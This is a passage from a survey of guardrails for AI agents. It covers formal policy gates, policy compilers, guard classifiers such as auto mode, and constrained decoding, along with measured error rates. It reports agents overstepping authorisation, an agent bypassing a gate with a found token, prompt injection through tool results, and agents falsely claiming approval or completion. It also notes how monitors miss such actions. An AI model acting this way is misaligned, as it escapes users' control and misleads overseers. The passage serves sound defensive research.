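Code that evaluates rules can contain bugs. To guard against this, Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of their policy language a second time, using an existing Lean library for temporal logic, which deals with order in time. Its operators normally refer to future events, so they supply the history with the newest event first. "Next" then means the previous event, "eventually" means that something happened at least once, and "until" corresponds to SINCE.

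They then proved that, for every possible history, the running code returns true exactly when the logical definition does. It follows that any call LeanGuard allows satisfies the formula as the logic defines it (the soundness theorem). Lean checks these proofs when it builds the policy, so LeanGuard does not have to prove anything while the agent works.

In practice, the agent cannot make a change that the policy denies, whatever it has read or concluded. In the τ²-bench runs, none of the calls that LeanGuard denied was executed. This guarantee holds only if the adapter reports the database's contents accurately and every consequential call passes through LeanGuard. The second condition fails when an agent finds a token and sends its own request to the database, as in the PocketOS case.

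The theorem also does not show that the Lean policy is the right one, because the proofs compare the code only with that policy and not with the written policy it is based on. For τ²-bench, the researchers had a language model draft the rules from the benchmark's written policies and then corrected them by hand. Two of the resulting rules are stricter than the written policy, and 164 of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped were stopped only by those two rules. The Lean policy also omits parts of the written policy, including a rule about when the agent may transfer a customer to a human.

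Consent is another weak point. The theorem covers whether an unused confirmation exists, but not how a customer's words become a confirmation record. In the experiments, a language model stood in for the trusted screen and made some mistakes, such as recording an approval without the customer's payment limit.

### From a policy document to rules

The three τ²-bench policies for LeanGuard take up 583 lines of Lean, and people had to review all of them. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tried to automate that step in *NOMOS*. Their compiler reads a policy document and produces rules for a gate that decides without a model.

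A NOMOS rule specifies a condition, the tools it guards and the sentence it came from. A *forbidden* rule blocks a tool while the condition is true, and a *precondition* blocks it until the condition becomes true. When a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call but a forbidden rule lets it through, so the compiler prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

Compilation takes four passes:

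1. **PARSE** splits the document into clauses and notes which section each came from.
2. **EXTRACT** uses a language model to turn each clause into candidate rules. The model can only complete the phrase "block when" with a condition from a fixed list. In an earlier version it wrote rules freely and sometimes reversed them, so that they blocked the permitted case. The compiler runs this pass five times because the model's answers vary.
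3. **RESOLVE** checks every candidate with ordinary code and repairs or rejects the faulty ones. A vote then removes rules that too few of the five runs produced.
4. **MATERIALIZE** writes out the remaining rules with their source clauses, together with a report of every repair and rejection.

For example, the airline policy has the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". EXTRACT turns it into a rule that blocks `update_reservation_flights` while the cabin is basic economy. RESOLVE then confirms that the condition is on the list, that the tool exists and that the tool takes the reservation number the condition needs.

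These checks take little computation because they only compare names. They use the tools' published descriptions and two tables that a person prepares in advance. One table lists the tools that can change each condition, such as the lookup that authenticates a customer. The other lists the arguments each condition reads.

### Defects in the compiled rules

The clearest defect comes from the retail policy, which requires the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation by finding their user ID. The model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until the user is authenticated. The only way to authenticate anyone is to use one of two lookups, which find a user ID by email or by name and postcode. The rule blocks these too, so the agent could never have used any tool. A human employee would understand the instruction without noticing the problem, but a gate applies the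 rule as written. RESOLVE repairs the rule by exempting the two lookups.

The airline policy requires the customer's approval before any change to the database. A second defect was that some candidate rules also required it for eight read-only tools, so the agent would have needed permission to check a flight's status. RESOLVE limits confirmation rules to tools that make changes.

Other candidate rules check an argument that the tool does not have. Five of them apply the airline's insurance clause to the tool for changing flights. In the airline and retail systems, a rule like this blocks the tool permanently because its condition can never be met.

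The same mismatch can also disable a rule. When Yu and colleagues compiled policies for AgentDojo, some versions applied a rule about unknown recipients to an email tool. The rule checks an argument named `recipient`, but the tool's argument is named `recipients`, so the rule let every email through. Neither error would be obvious to someone skimming the list of rules.

The table shows what happened to all the candidates.

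| Outcome | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Repaired: rule blocked the tool that satisfies it | 0 | 4 |
| Repaired: confirmation demanded for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| Rule reads an argument the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| Rejected: no tool can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| Rejected: rule covers "all tools" and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Rejected: too few of the five runs produced it | 3 | 1 |
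| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| **Rules enforced** | **10** | **5** |

Only 10 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 5 of 53 for retail are kept, but most of the drop is harmless because five runs over the same document produce many copies of the same rule. The share of candidates with a structural defect, 37% for the airline and 13% for retail, is a better measure of unreliability.

Yu and colleagues also ran the compiler without the checks, using a fresh set of candidates. It produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could not work, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which could not work. With all the checks on, every rule could work. A larger commercial model still needed the checks. It also wrote rules that read missing arguments, and it produced an airline authentication rule that would have blocked all 14 tools, in a system that has no tool for authentication.

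The checks examine one rule at a time, so two rules can still block each other if each guards the tool that would satisfy the other. They also can't detect when the model has left out a rule. The compiler drew candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy, and the gate does not enforce anything in the rest. Outsiders can inspect the finished rules but can't repeat the compilation, because the company that built NOMOS has not released the compiler.

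### Replaying old transcripts

A rule can pass every structural check and still be wrong. The telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a ban on sending payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The rule passed RESOLVE because the condition and tool exist and the arguments match.

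NOMOS catches such rules by applying new rules to each call recorded in transcripts of an agent that ran without a gate. It flags a combination of rule and tool if the rule would have refused at least 90% of the calls to that tool in successful runs.

The payment rule would have refused 47 of 49 such requests. The compiler had also applied it to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. Removing the rule from the first tool was therefore enough, and the line-restoring tool could keep it.

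The replay is a rough filter. A successful run can contain a call that the policy forbids, so not every refusal in it is a false block. The replay also cannot show how a live agent would have responded to the refusal. A rule that is wrong only some of the time stays below the 90% threshold. The rule about basic economy passed both the structural checks and the replay, even though the airline's policy lets customers upgrade the cabin if they keep the same flights. Yu and colleagues examined 15 of the rule's refusals. All 15 were attempts to change only the cabin, and at least four were clearly false blocks.

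Among the airline combinations, the confirmation rule on bookings was closest to the threshold, with 5 of 6 calls refused. Most refusals of this kind happened because the agent had relied on a single "yes" to make a second change. NOMOS, like LeanGuard, accepts each confirmation only once.

That rule can also stop an agent from correcting a harmless mistake. In one run, the customer confirmed a booking, but the call failed because of a data-format error. When the agent tried the same booking again, the gate blocked it because the failed attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent could have asked the customer to confirm again, but it said it could not complete the booking and transferred them to a human. Yu and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that an agent that keeps retrying can drift from what the customer approved. That is a real risk when a retry changes the price or the flight,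 but a weaker reason to block a retry that only fixes a format. A gate could distinguish the two cases by comparing the arguments of the failed call with those of the retry.

### Tests, proofs and failure traces

Generated rules can also be tested like ordinary software. Yu and colleagues describe a system by Zwerdling and colleagues (2025) that turns a policy document into guard code for each tool. A language model writes examples of compliance and violation, and the system derives tests from them and rewrites each guard until it passes. This could catch a reversed rule like the telecom one, which NOMOS's structural checks miss. But the tests cover only the situations in the model's examples, and if the model misreads a clause, it may write the same mistake into both the test and the code.

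*VeriGuard* (2025) uses formal proof instead. Yu and colleagues report that it generates policy code and a contract stating what must be true before and after the code runs. A verification program tries to prove that the code fulfils the contract, and if it finds a counterexample, VeriGuard revises the code and tries again. This is a stronger guarantee than NOMOS offers, but someone has to supply a correct contract for every policy. VeriGuard also uses a language model during the run to match the agent's data to the inputs of the policy code. If the model passes on the wrong booking date, the code will apply the 24-hour rule correctly but to the wrong date. LeanGuard does this matching in its adapter, which is ordinary code.

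*AgentGuard* (2026) derives its rules from 461 recorded failures of coding agents rather than from a policy document. Its developers condensed these failures into 15 guardrails. Before tools run, AgentGuard picks the category that best fits the current instruction and loads only the guardrails for that category. Learning from failures can produce rules for situations that few policy documents mention, such as what to do when a command or file does not exist. However, each recorded task contained one step that researchers had planted to provoke bad behaviour, such as an unsafe request or an ambiguous instruction. The rules may therefore fit provoked failures better than the mistakes agents make on their own.

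## How does a model judge whether an action stays on task?

In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a developer told a coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some kept only on the developer's computer and others on a server the team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some with a search pattern and issued a command to delete them. The command was well formed and clearly related to the request, but the developer may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

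Fixed rules are bad at judging whether an action stays on task. A gate that blocks every deletion on the server also blocks the deletions a developer asked for. A gate could instead require confirmation each time, as LeanGuard does for exchanges in the online shop. That is practical for a handful of tools, but a coding agent with a shell can delete, publish or overwrite things in countless ways, and whether each is acceptable depends on what the user asked for. Some products therefore have a guard model decide by comparing the proposed action with the request.

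### A tool call's path through auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced on March 24, 2026, works this way. The harness sorts each tool call into one of three tiers:

- **Harmless tools and approved patterns.** File reads and searches run at once, as do calls that match the user's own allow rules. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that permits any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.
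- **Edits inside the project folder.** These also run without review, since the developer can inspect and reverse them through version control.
- **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, external tools and file operations outside the project go to the guard model, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. In the fast stage, the model gives only a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the call, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If the call isn't flagged, it runs. Otherwise, the model gets the same input with a different final instruction and reasons step by step before it decides. Most calls pass the fast stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

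The branch deletion is a shell command, so it goes to the classifier. Suppose the fast stage flags it. In the reasoning stage, the model compares the command with more than twenty block rules, including one against irreversible destruction. It then looks for an exception, but the default ones are narrow, such as installing packages that the project already lists. Finally, it considers what the user authorised. Under its prompt, it must treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The user mentioned old branches, but the agent chose the server and the search pattern, so the classifier blocks the command.

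The same command would probably pass if the user had asked to delete those branches on the server. However, by August 2026, Anthropic had added a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside address, which the classifier should block even when the user requests them.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's own text because the agent might write that "the user implicitly approved this earlier", which the classifier could accept. It also removes all tool results because attackers can plant instructions in them. If a planted file tells the agent to send passwords to a website, the classifier never sees the file, but it does see an outgoing request that the user never asked for.

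If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, a classifier that sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic also tested other inputs. When the classifier could also read the agent's text and the tool results, it did worse on overeager actions. When it saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

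When one agent delegates work to another, the first agent's instruction appears where the user's message would be. Because the classifier trusts user messages, any task then looks authorised. The harness therefore also runs the classifier when the first agent delegates, while the user's real request is still visible.

The harness can supply some missing facts itself. Before a command that could discard unsaved code changes, it now gives the classifier the state of the repository, and before an upload it checks whether the destination is public. Like LeanGuard's database snapshot, these facts do not depend on what the agent reports. After Anthropic added this context, the safety company Apollo Research retested the classifier on synthetic attacks, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had already shared some of those attacks with Anthropic, but the classifier also caught about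 half of the previously missed attacks in a set Anthropic never saw.

Claude Code's `/goal` command uses a model to judge whether the agent has reached a goal set by the user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), this model runs no commands and reads no files, so it relies on what the agent has brought into the conversation. Passing all the login tests works as a goal because the test output appears there, but "finish the project" is risky because the agent can satisfy it just by claiming to be done.

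### Error rates by stage

Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of actions. A miss is a dangerous action that the classifier lets through.

| Test set | Error | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

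The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the false blocks. It also adds misses, because it can only release calls that the fast stage has flagged. The fast stage had flagged more than half of the overeager actions that got through.

The 17% represents about nine of 52 actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 actions also come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out actions that nobody noticed.

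In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic says it has not found a prompt change that fixes this without causing larger problems.

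Models do much better when permission is written down. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on pairs of situations in which the operation is the same but only one permits it. For example, a refund is allowed under an active delegation but forbidden after the delegation is revoked. Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose open model, and GPT-OSS Safeguard, OpenAI's open guard model, judged all 160 test cases correctly. Qwen3Guard allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, which is unsurprising because it classifies harmful content and an unauthorised refund contains none.

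Adding a second guard model can prevent wrong approvals, but it can also block many more legitimate requests. In a harder test by Jing and colleagues, with 1,215 requests under formal access policies, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request. Requiring Safeguard's approval as well removed that error but blocked another 171 legitimate requests.

### What a 0.4% false-block rate means over a long run

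A false-block rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but an agent can make hundreds of calls. If the classifier reviews 200 calls and each has an independent 0.4% chance of a false block, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-0.004)^{200}\approx 0.55$$

or about 55%. In practice the errors probably cluster, because an agent often repeats similar commands. That would leave more sessions with no false block and some sessions with several. The payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that about 10% of its sessions included a denial of any kind, correct or not. Many of those sessions were presumably much shorter than 200 reviewed calls.

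How often a block is correct depends on how common dangerous calls are, which nobody has published for ordinary use. Assume that 1 call in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 1,000 calls, the classifier then catches the dangerous one 83% of the time, for an average of 0.83 correct blocks. It also wrongly blocks 0.4% of the 999 safe calls, or about 4. The share of blocks that are correct is

$$\frac{0.83}{0.83+4.0}\approx 0.17$$

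or about 17%. With the fast stage alone, there would be 85 false blocks for every 1,000 calls, and only about 1% of blocks would be correct. If 1 call in 100 were dangerous, about 68% of the two-stage classifier's blocks would be correct.

So even if a guard model has a low error rate, most of its blocks can be mistakes. This is tolerable in auto mode because the agent can usually continue by another route. It would be much worse in a system that ended the run or called a human after every block.

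### Auto mode against human approval

By August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern safe commands, so the high rate alone does not prove that users are careless. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them. Many had also reduced the number of prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

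To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what was described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect because only the text had changed.

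The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that the tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Neither stopped the remaining 110. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

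The gap is too large to be chance, but the setting probably exaggerates it. Testers in an artificial project had nothing to lose, and a developer may read a command more carefully when it targets the company's production database. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas auto mode is known to be weaker on actions that the user seems to have partly authorised. The study also reports only how often each side caught danger. Still, the decline within sessions is consistent with approval fatigue.

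Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each one on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

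The data come from real use rather than a test, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its share of harmful ones would fall even if auto mode prevented no harm. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

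OpenAI's Codex has a similar guard called Auto-review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it judges only requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI reports that it approves about 99% of these requests and that sessions stop for a human roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval. Like the 97% approval rate for humans, the 99% rate does not show how many dangerous actions get through.

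An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives some idea of how well these checks stop prompt injection. Auto-review reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. On recent Claude models, the rate was already only 0.09% without auto mode, and auto mode reduced it to zero. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

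### Vague requests and hidden effects

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 server-administration requests that had a clear goal but deliberately left the target or the acceptable risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorisation. One cause was that 36.8% of all changes were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier does not check.

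The classifier did poorly even on the 160 actions it reviewed. It missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 29.7%, but it also blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. On these requests, a block was almost no help in telling whether an action was authorised. Ji and colleagues point out that their workload differs from the ordinary traffic behind Anthropic's 17%. Their test also dates from April, before Anthropic gave the classifier more context. The results are still relevant to "clean up old branches", because it is the kind of request they tested.

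Another weakness is that a command's text may not show what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which runs whatever instructions a project's Makefile contains under the name "clean". It deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Auto mode's classifier can examine a script that the agent has just written, because the text is part of a tool call. If the script was already in the project, the classifier receives only its name.

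Wu and colleagues built a guard called Caper that runs each command before judging it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's environment, runs the command with the network switched off, and records changed files, attempted connections and any reading of passwords. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the result if the model approves it; otherwise, it restores the saved copy and sends the agent the reason.

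The guard was tested on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The table shows how the guard's results changed with the information it had.

| Information given to the guard | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 71.6% | none |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
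| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A suspicious guard can prevent most of the harm without seeing the effects of actions, but it also blocks most of the safe counterparts of harmful actions. Observing the effects let the guard distinguish between the two.

With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When Wu and colleagues replaced its classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, the figure fell to 6.9%. They ran both with an OpenAI model as the judge and a Chinese model as the agent, so the results compare the two designs, not Anthropic's product as sold. Caper can undo changes to local files but cannot take back an email or a payment, so it suits a coding agent better than an airline's agent.

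### TS-Guard and single steps

Auto mode uses a large general-purpose model with a detailed prompt. Another option is to train a small model for the task, as Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) did in *ToolSafe*. Their model, TS-Guard, has about 7 billion parameters and judges each tool call before it runs. Unlike auto mode's classifier, it reads the full history, including tool results.

TS-Guard writes a short analysis and then judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed call is connected to an attack, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe. During training, the model lost a third of its reward for each wrong answer. Mou and colleagues found that training on all three questions worked better than training on the safety rating alone. ToolSafe also passes the analysis to the agent so it can revise the call.

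Researchers tested TS-Guard on recorded steps from three benchmarks, counting controversial steps as unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe steps that the model flags.

| Benchmark | TS-Guard accuracy | TS-Guard recall | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm (harmful user requests) | 84.8% | 97.0% | 75.2% | 96.2% |
| ASB (various attacks on agents) | 95.0% | 93.9% | 65.8% | 60.1% |
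| AgentDojo (planted instructions) | 91.7% | 89.5% | 55.7% | 100% |

Models commonly flag harmless steps once a planted instruction appears anywhere in the history. For this reason, GPT-4o was right only 55.7% of the time on AgentDojo, even though it caught every unsafe step. Auto mode's classifier avoids this mistake because it never reads tool results. TS-Guard makes it less often than GPT-4o. Its AgentDojo scores imply that it flagged about 64 of 868 safe steps, or 7.4%. At that rate, a legitimate run of ten steps would more likely than not be falsely blocked at least once. The ASB score is probably the most inflated of the three, since TS-Guard's training data included other parts of ASB.

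On the hidden-effect tasks of Wu and colleagues, TS-Guard blocked 8.8% of the harmful commands and 8.8% of their safe counterparts, so it could not distinguish them. This is unsurprising for a model that judges text, but it means high scores on planted instructions do not carry over to other dangers.

### Unrelated and unsafe actions

An action can be off task without being dangerous. While cancelling a booking, the flight agent might waste a step by checking the weather in Lisbon, or do harm by cancelling another passenger's seat. If a guard labels both actions "block", its output doesn't show which one was harmful.

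*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) distinguishes unrelated actions from unsafe ones in a benchmark for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. A guard receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the next action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. An unsafe action risks a serious side effect that the task does not require, such as changing the wrong file or weakening a security setting.

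The best guard tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9% of 324 actions correctly. It made no mistakes on actions from ordinary tasks. The difficult cases came from tasks where the researchers had changed the computer's state to create a trap. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, but the browser also holds history from other sites that the agent should keep. On 58 actions from such tasks, no guard scored above 0.48 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that weighs the three labels equally.

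Scores also transferred poorly between benchmarks. DeAction, an existing guard for computer-use agents, reached 84% accuracy on the benchmark its developers published with it. With the same underlying model, it reached 58% on OSGuard and recognised only 21% of the unsafe actions.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then put the Gemini guard in front of an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 45 complete tasks with traps. Without the guard, the agent finished 62.2% of the tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. With it, the safe share stayed at 62.2%, unsafe completions fell to 33.3%, and the guard halted 4.4% of the runs. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another, but it also halted a run that had previously succeeded. Too few runs changed to tell whether the guard helps overall, but the test shows that a guard can look good on single actions and barely affect complete tasks.

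*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives unsafe actions more weight than merely unrelated ones. Its tool presents a guard with calls that a task does not need, whether or not an agent would ever propose them, and records which ones the guard would allow. Allowing an unnecessary but reversible read, such as a balance check during a rent payment, counts 1 point, while allowing an irreversible payment to a stranger counts 27. Two of the five defences tested had almost the same permissiveness score, but the share of legitimate tasks completed differed by 37 percentage points, so permissiveness is a poor predictor of how much useful work gets done.

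### Whole trajectories

Some errors become visible only over several steps. Reading a customer file and sending an email are each normal, but emailing that file to a stranger is not. In *AgentDoG 1.5*, Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained small guard models to read an agent's whole trajectory, meaning every action and result in a run, and label it safe or unsafe. They also trained the models to identify where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow.

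On ATBench, a set of 1,000 trajectories, about half of them unsafe, the best version, which has 4 billion parameters, reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5.4 and 76.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. After extra training on the trajectory formats of Codex and OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, the same version scored 84.4% on Codex-format trajectories and 87.6% on OpenClaw-format ones. On R-Judge, an older and apparently easier benchmark, it scored 90.4%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.3%.

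The ATBench result implies that the model flagged about 95 of the 503 safe trajectories (19%) and missed about 121 of the 497 unsafe ones (24%). Wrongly stopping one in five harmless conversations would be unacceptable for an airline, where nearly every conversation is harmless. The model was much worse at explaining its verdicts, naming the correct type of failure for only 9.5% of unsafe trajectories. A sister model trained specifically for diagnosis did so for 27.5%.

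Liu and colleagues also used their models as a live guard on OpenClaw. To save time, the guard runs only once, just before the agent sends its final reply. In 260 attempts to extract confidential instructions from the agent, the share of unsafe replies that reached the user fell from 41.9% to 26.9%. In a smaller set of 35 attacks, it fell from 94.3% to 42.9%, although the older Llama Guard 3 did slightly better, at 40.0%. The researchers chose cases in which blocking the final reply could still prevent the harm, which excludes some of the most serious errors. If the flight agent has already refunded the wrong customer, for example, the guard can block the message announcing the refund but not the refund itself. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend adding checks on selected tool calls and human approval for high-risk actions.

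## Does forcing an output into a valid format make it correct?

The harness has to be able to parse a tool call before any guardrail can check it. The flight agent's `cancel_reservation` call might need a six-character booking code, a number of seats and a reason from a fixed list. Developers write such requirements down in a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, the type of each value and any limits. They can enforce the schema by checking the finished output and asking the model to try again if it is invalid, or by preventing the model from writing anything invalid. Both methods are good at producing valid output, but a valid call can still cancel the wrong number of seats.

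### Validating and asking again

With validate-and-retry, the harness uses ordinary code to check the model's finished output against the schema. If the check fails, the harness sends the error message back to the model, which writes a new version. This continues until the output is valid or the retries run out.

In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Amit Verma (2026) measured this loop on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. The models answered questions in three steps, each with its own schema and up to three retries. Only 75.7% of first attempts were valid, but 948 of 973 runs completed all three steps.

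Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 24 of the 25 incomplete runs. It wrapped every first attempt in a Markdown code fence, the marks chat programs use to display code, and the parser rejected them all. In those 24 runs, a text field was already too long, but the first error message covered only the parsing failure. In 23 of them, the model had one retry left when it received the length error. Amit Verma suggests removing the fence before composing the error message, but did not test this.

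Returning the error to the model does not always help. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that retrying without showing the error worked better in its interactive tasks, because models often repeated an invalid query after seeing what was wrong with it.

A retry can also make a record valid by making it false. In *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (Shen, 2026), three small open models wrote structured treatment decisions for 320 clinical scenarios. Up to three rounds of repair raised the number of valid records from 854 to 950 out of 960. Most of the errors were differences in notation, such as "BD" instead of "BID" for "twice daily". But the schema also has fields for whether someone has checked for allergies and drug interactions, and these accept only `true`. If a model writes `false`, the validator reports an error, and the easiest fix is to change the value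 to `true`. Shen did not evaluate clinical correctness, so a valid record is not evidence that anyone did the checks.

### Masking invalid tokens

Constrained decoding restricts a language model's output while the model is generating it. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes how constrained decoding adds a check before the software picks. A program tests which tokens could come next without breaking the schema and sets the probability of all the others to zero, which is called masking. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

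Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the step like this:

$$P_C(s_t \mid x, R, s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid x, R, s_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s \in V_C} P(s \mid x, R, s_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $R$ is any reasoning the model has written, and $s_{<t}$ is the answer so far. $V_C$ is the set of tokens allowed next. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C]$ is 1 if $s_t$ is allowed and 0 otherwise, and $Z_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens before rescaling.

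Suppose a customer wants to cancel one seat in a booking for four people. The agent is about to fill in the `seats` field, which accepts only digits, and only three tokens have any probability.

| Next token | Before masking | Allowed | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `one` | 0.6 | No | 0 |
| `4` | 0.3 | Yes | 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 |
| `1` | 0.1 | Yes | 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 |

Without masking, the agent will most likely write `one`. The harness rejects that, and the error message gives the agent a chance to write `1`. With masking, the agent will most likely write `4`, and the harness cancels all four seats. Masking has replaced an invalid output with a valid but wrong one, which no format check can catch.

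Speed is no longer a strong argument against masking. Luv Verma's *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that masking reduced output speed by about 5 to 21% on the software tested. But some rules, such as a requirement that two fields agree, are hard to express as a mask, so many systems still need a validator afterwards.

### What masking fixes in small models

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models on 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a receipt or calling a function. Each model ran without constraints and with each of two constrained-decoding programs, Outlines and XGrammar. Both programs made every output valid. The table's content score measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the expected content the output contained.

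| Model (billions of parameters) | Valid without masking | Content score without masking | Content score with XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6) | 92.9% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.2 (1) | 78.6% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 78.6% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8) | 92.9% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 (4) | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Masking fixed all the type errors. On the receipt task, two models wrote prices as text, such as `"$4.98"`, where the schema required a number. With masking, they wrote the correct numbers. But masking could not add a missing step. One task required a web search and then an email, and the smallest Qwen model called only the search, with or without masking. Masking allowed this because the schema accepted a list with only one call.

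Chavan concludes that the remaining errors of meaning depend on model size. The evidence for this is thin, because the smallest model's failure to send the email accounts for its entire shortfall with XGrammar. The scores can also be too high. On the same task, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model got full marks for an email whose body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", because the scoring checked only that the body field was present.

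Somewhat larger models show the same limit. Luv Verma tested them on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calls. Enforcing a schema raised the share of valid calls by Qwen3-8B from 84.5% to 100%, but raised the share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls every time without the schema, and their accuracy stayed at about 55% with it. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) lists similar failures, including calls that leave out an optional argument the model could have inferred from the request.

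### Wrong answers in valid schemas

In these tests, masking left accuracy unchanged or improved it, but Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found cases where accuracy fell. Ray tested three models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems each, covering arithmetic, joining letters, tracking objects, true-or-false logic and simple tool calls. Each model answered every problem in five ways, giving 15,000 outputs. The table compares asking for JSON (a common data format) in the prompt with enforcing a schema that has room only for the answer.

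| Share of outputs | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced by masking |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in a valid output | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Software that can read only valid outputs would receive about the same number of right answers with or without masking. Masking mainly made errors harder to detect. Without it, 38.5% of outputs failed visibly, so the harness could have asked again, but with masking nearly every failure looked like a success. Both Qwen2.5 models lost accuracy with masking, while SmolLM2 gained because it was so bad at writing JSON unaided.

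Ray's second test is closer to an agent's work. Qwen2.5-1.5B received 200 requests to schedule a meeting and had to write the matching calendar call. All outputs were valid with and without masking, but the share of correct calls fell from 91.5% without masking to 48.0% with it. Of the 104 wrong calls, 102 had only the duration wrong. In one, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model booked 180 minutes.

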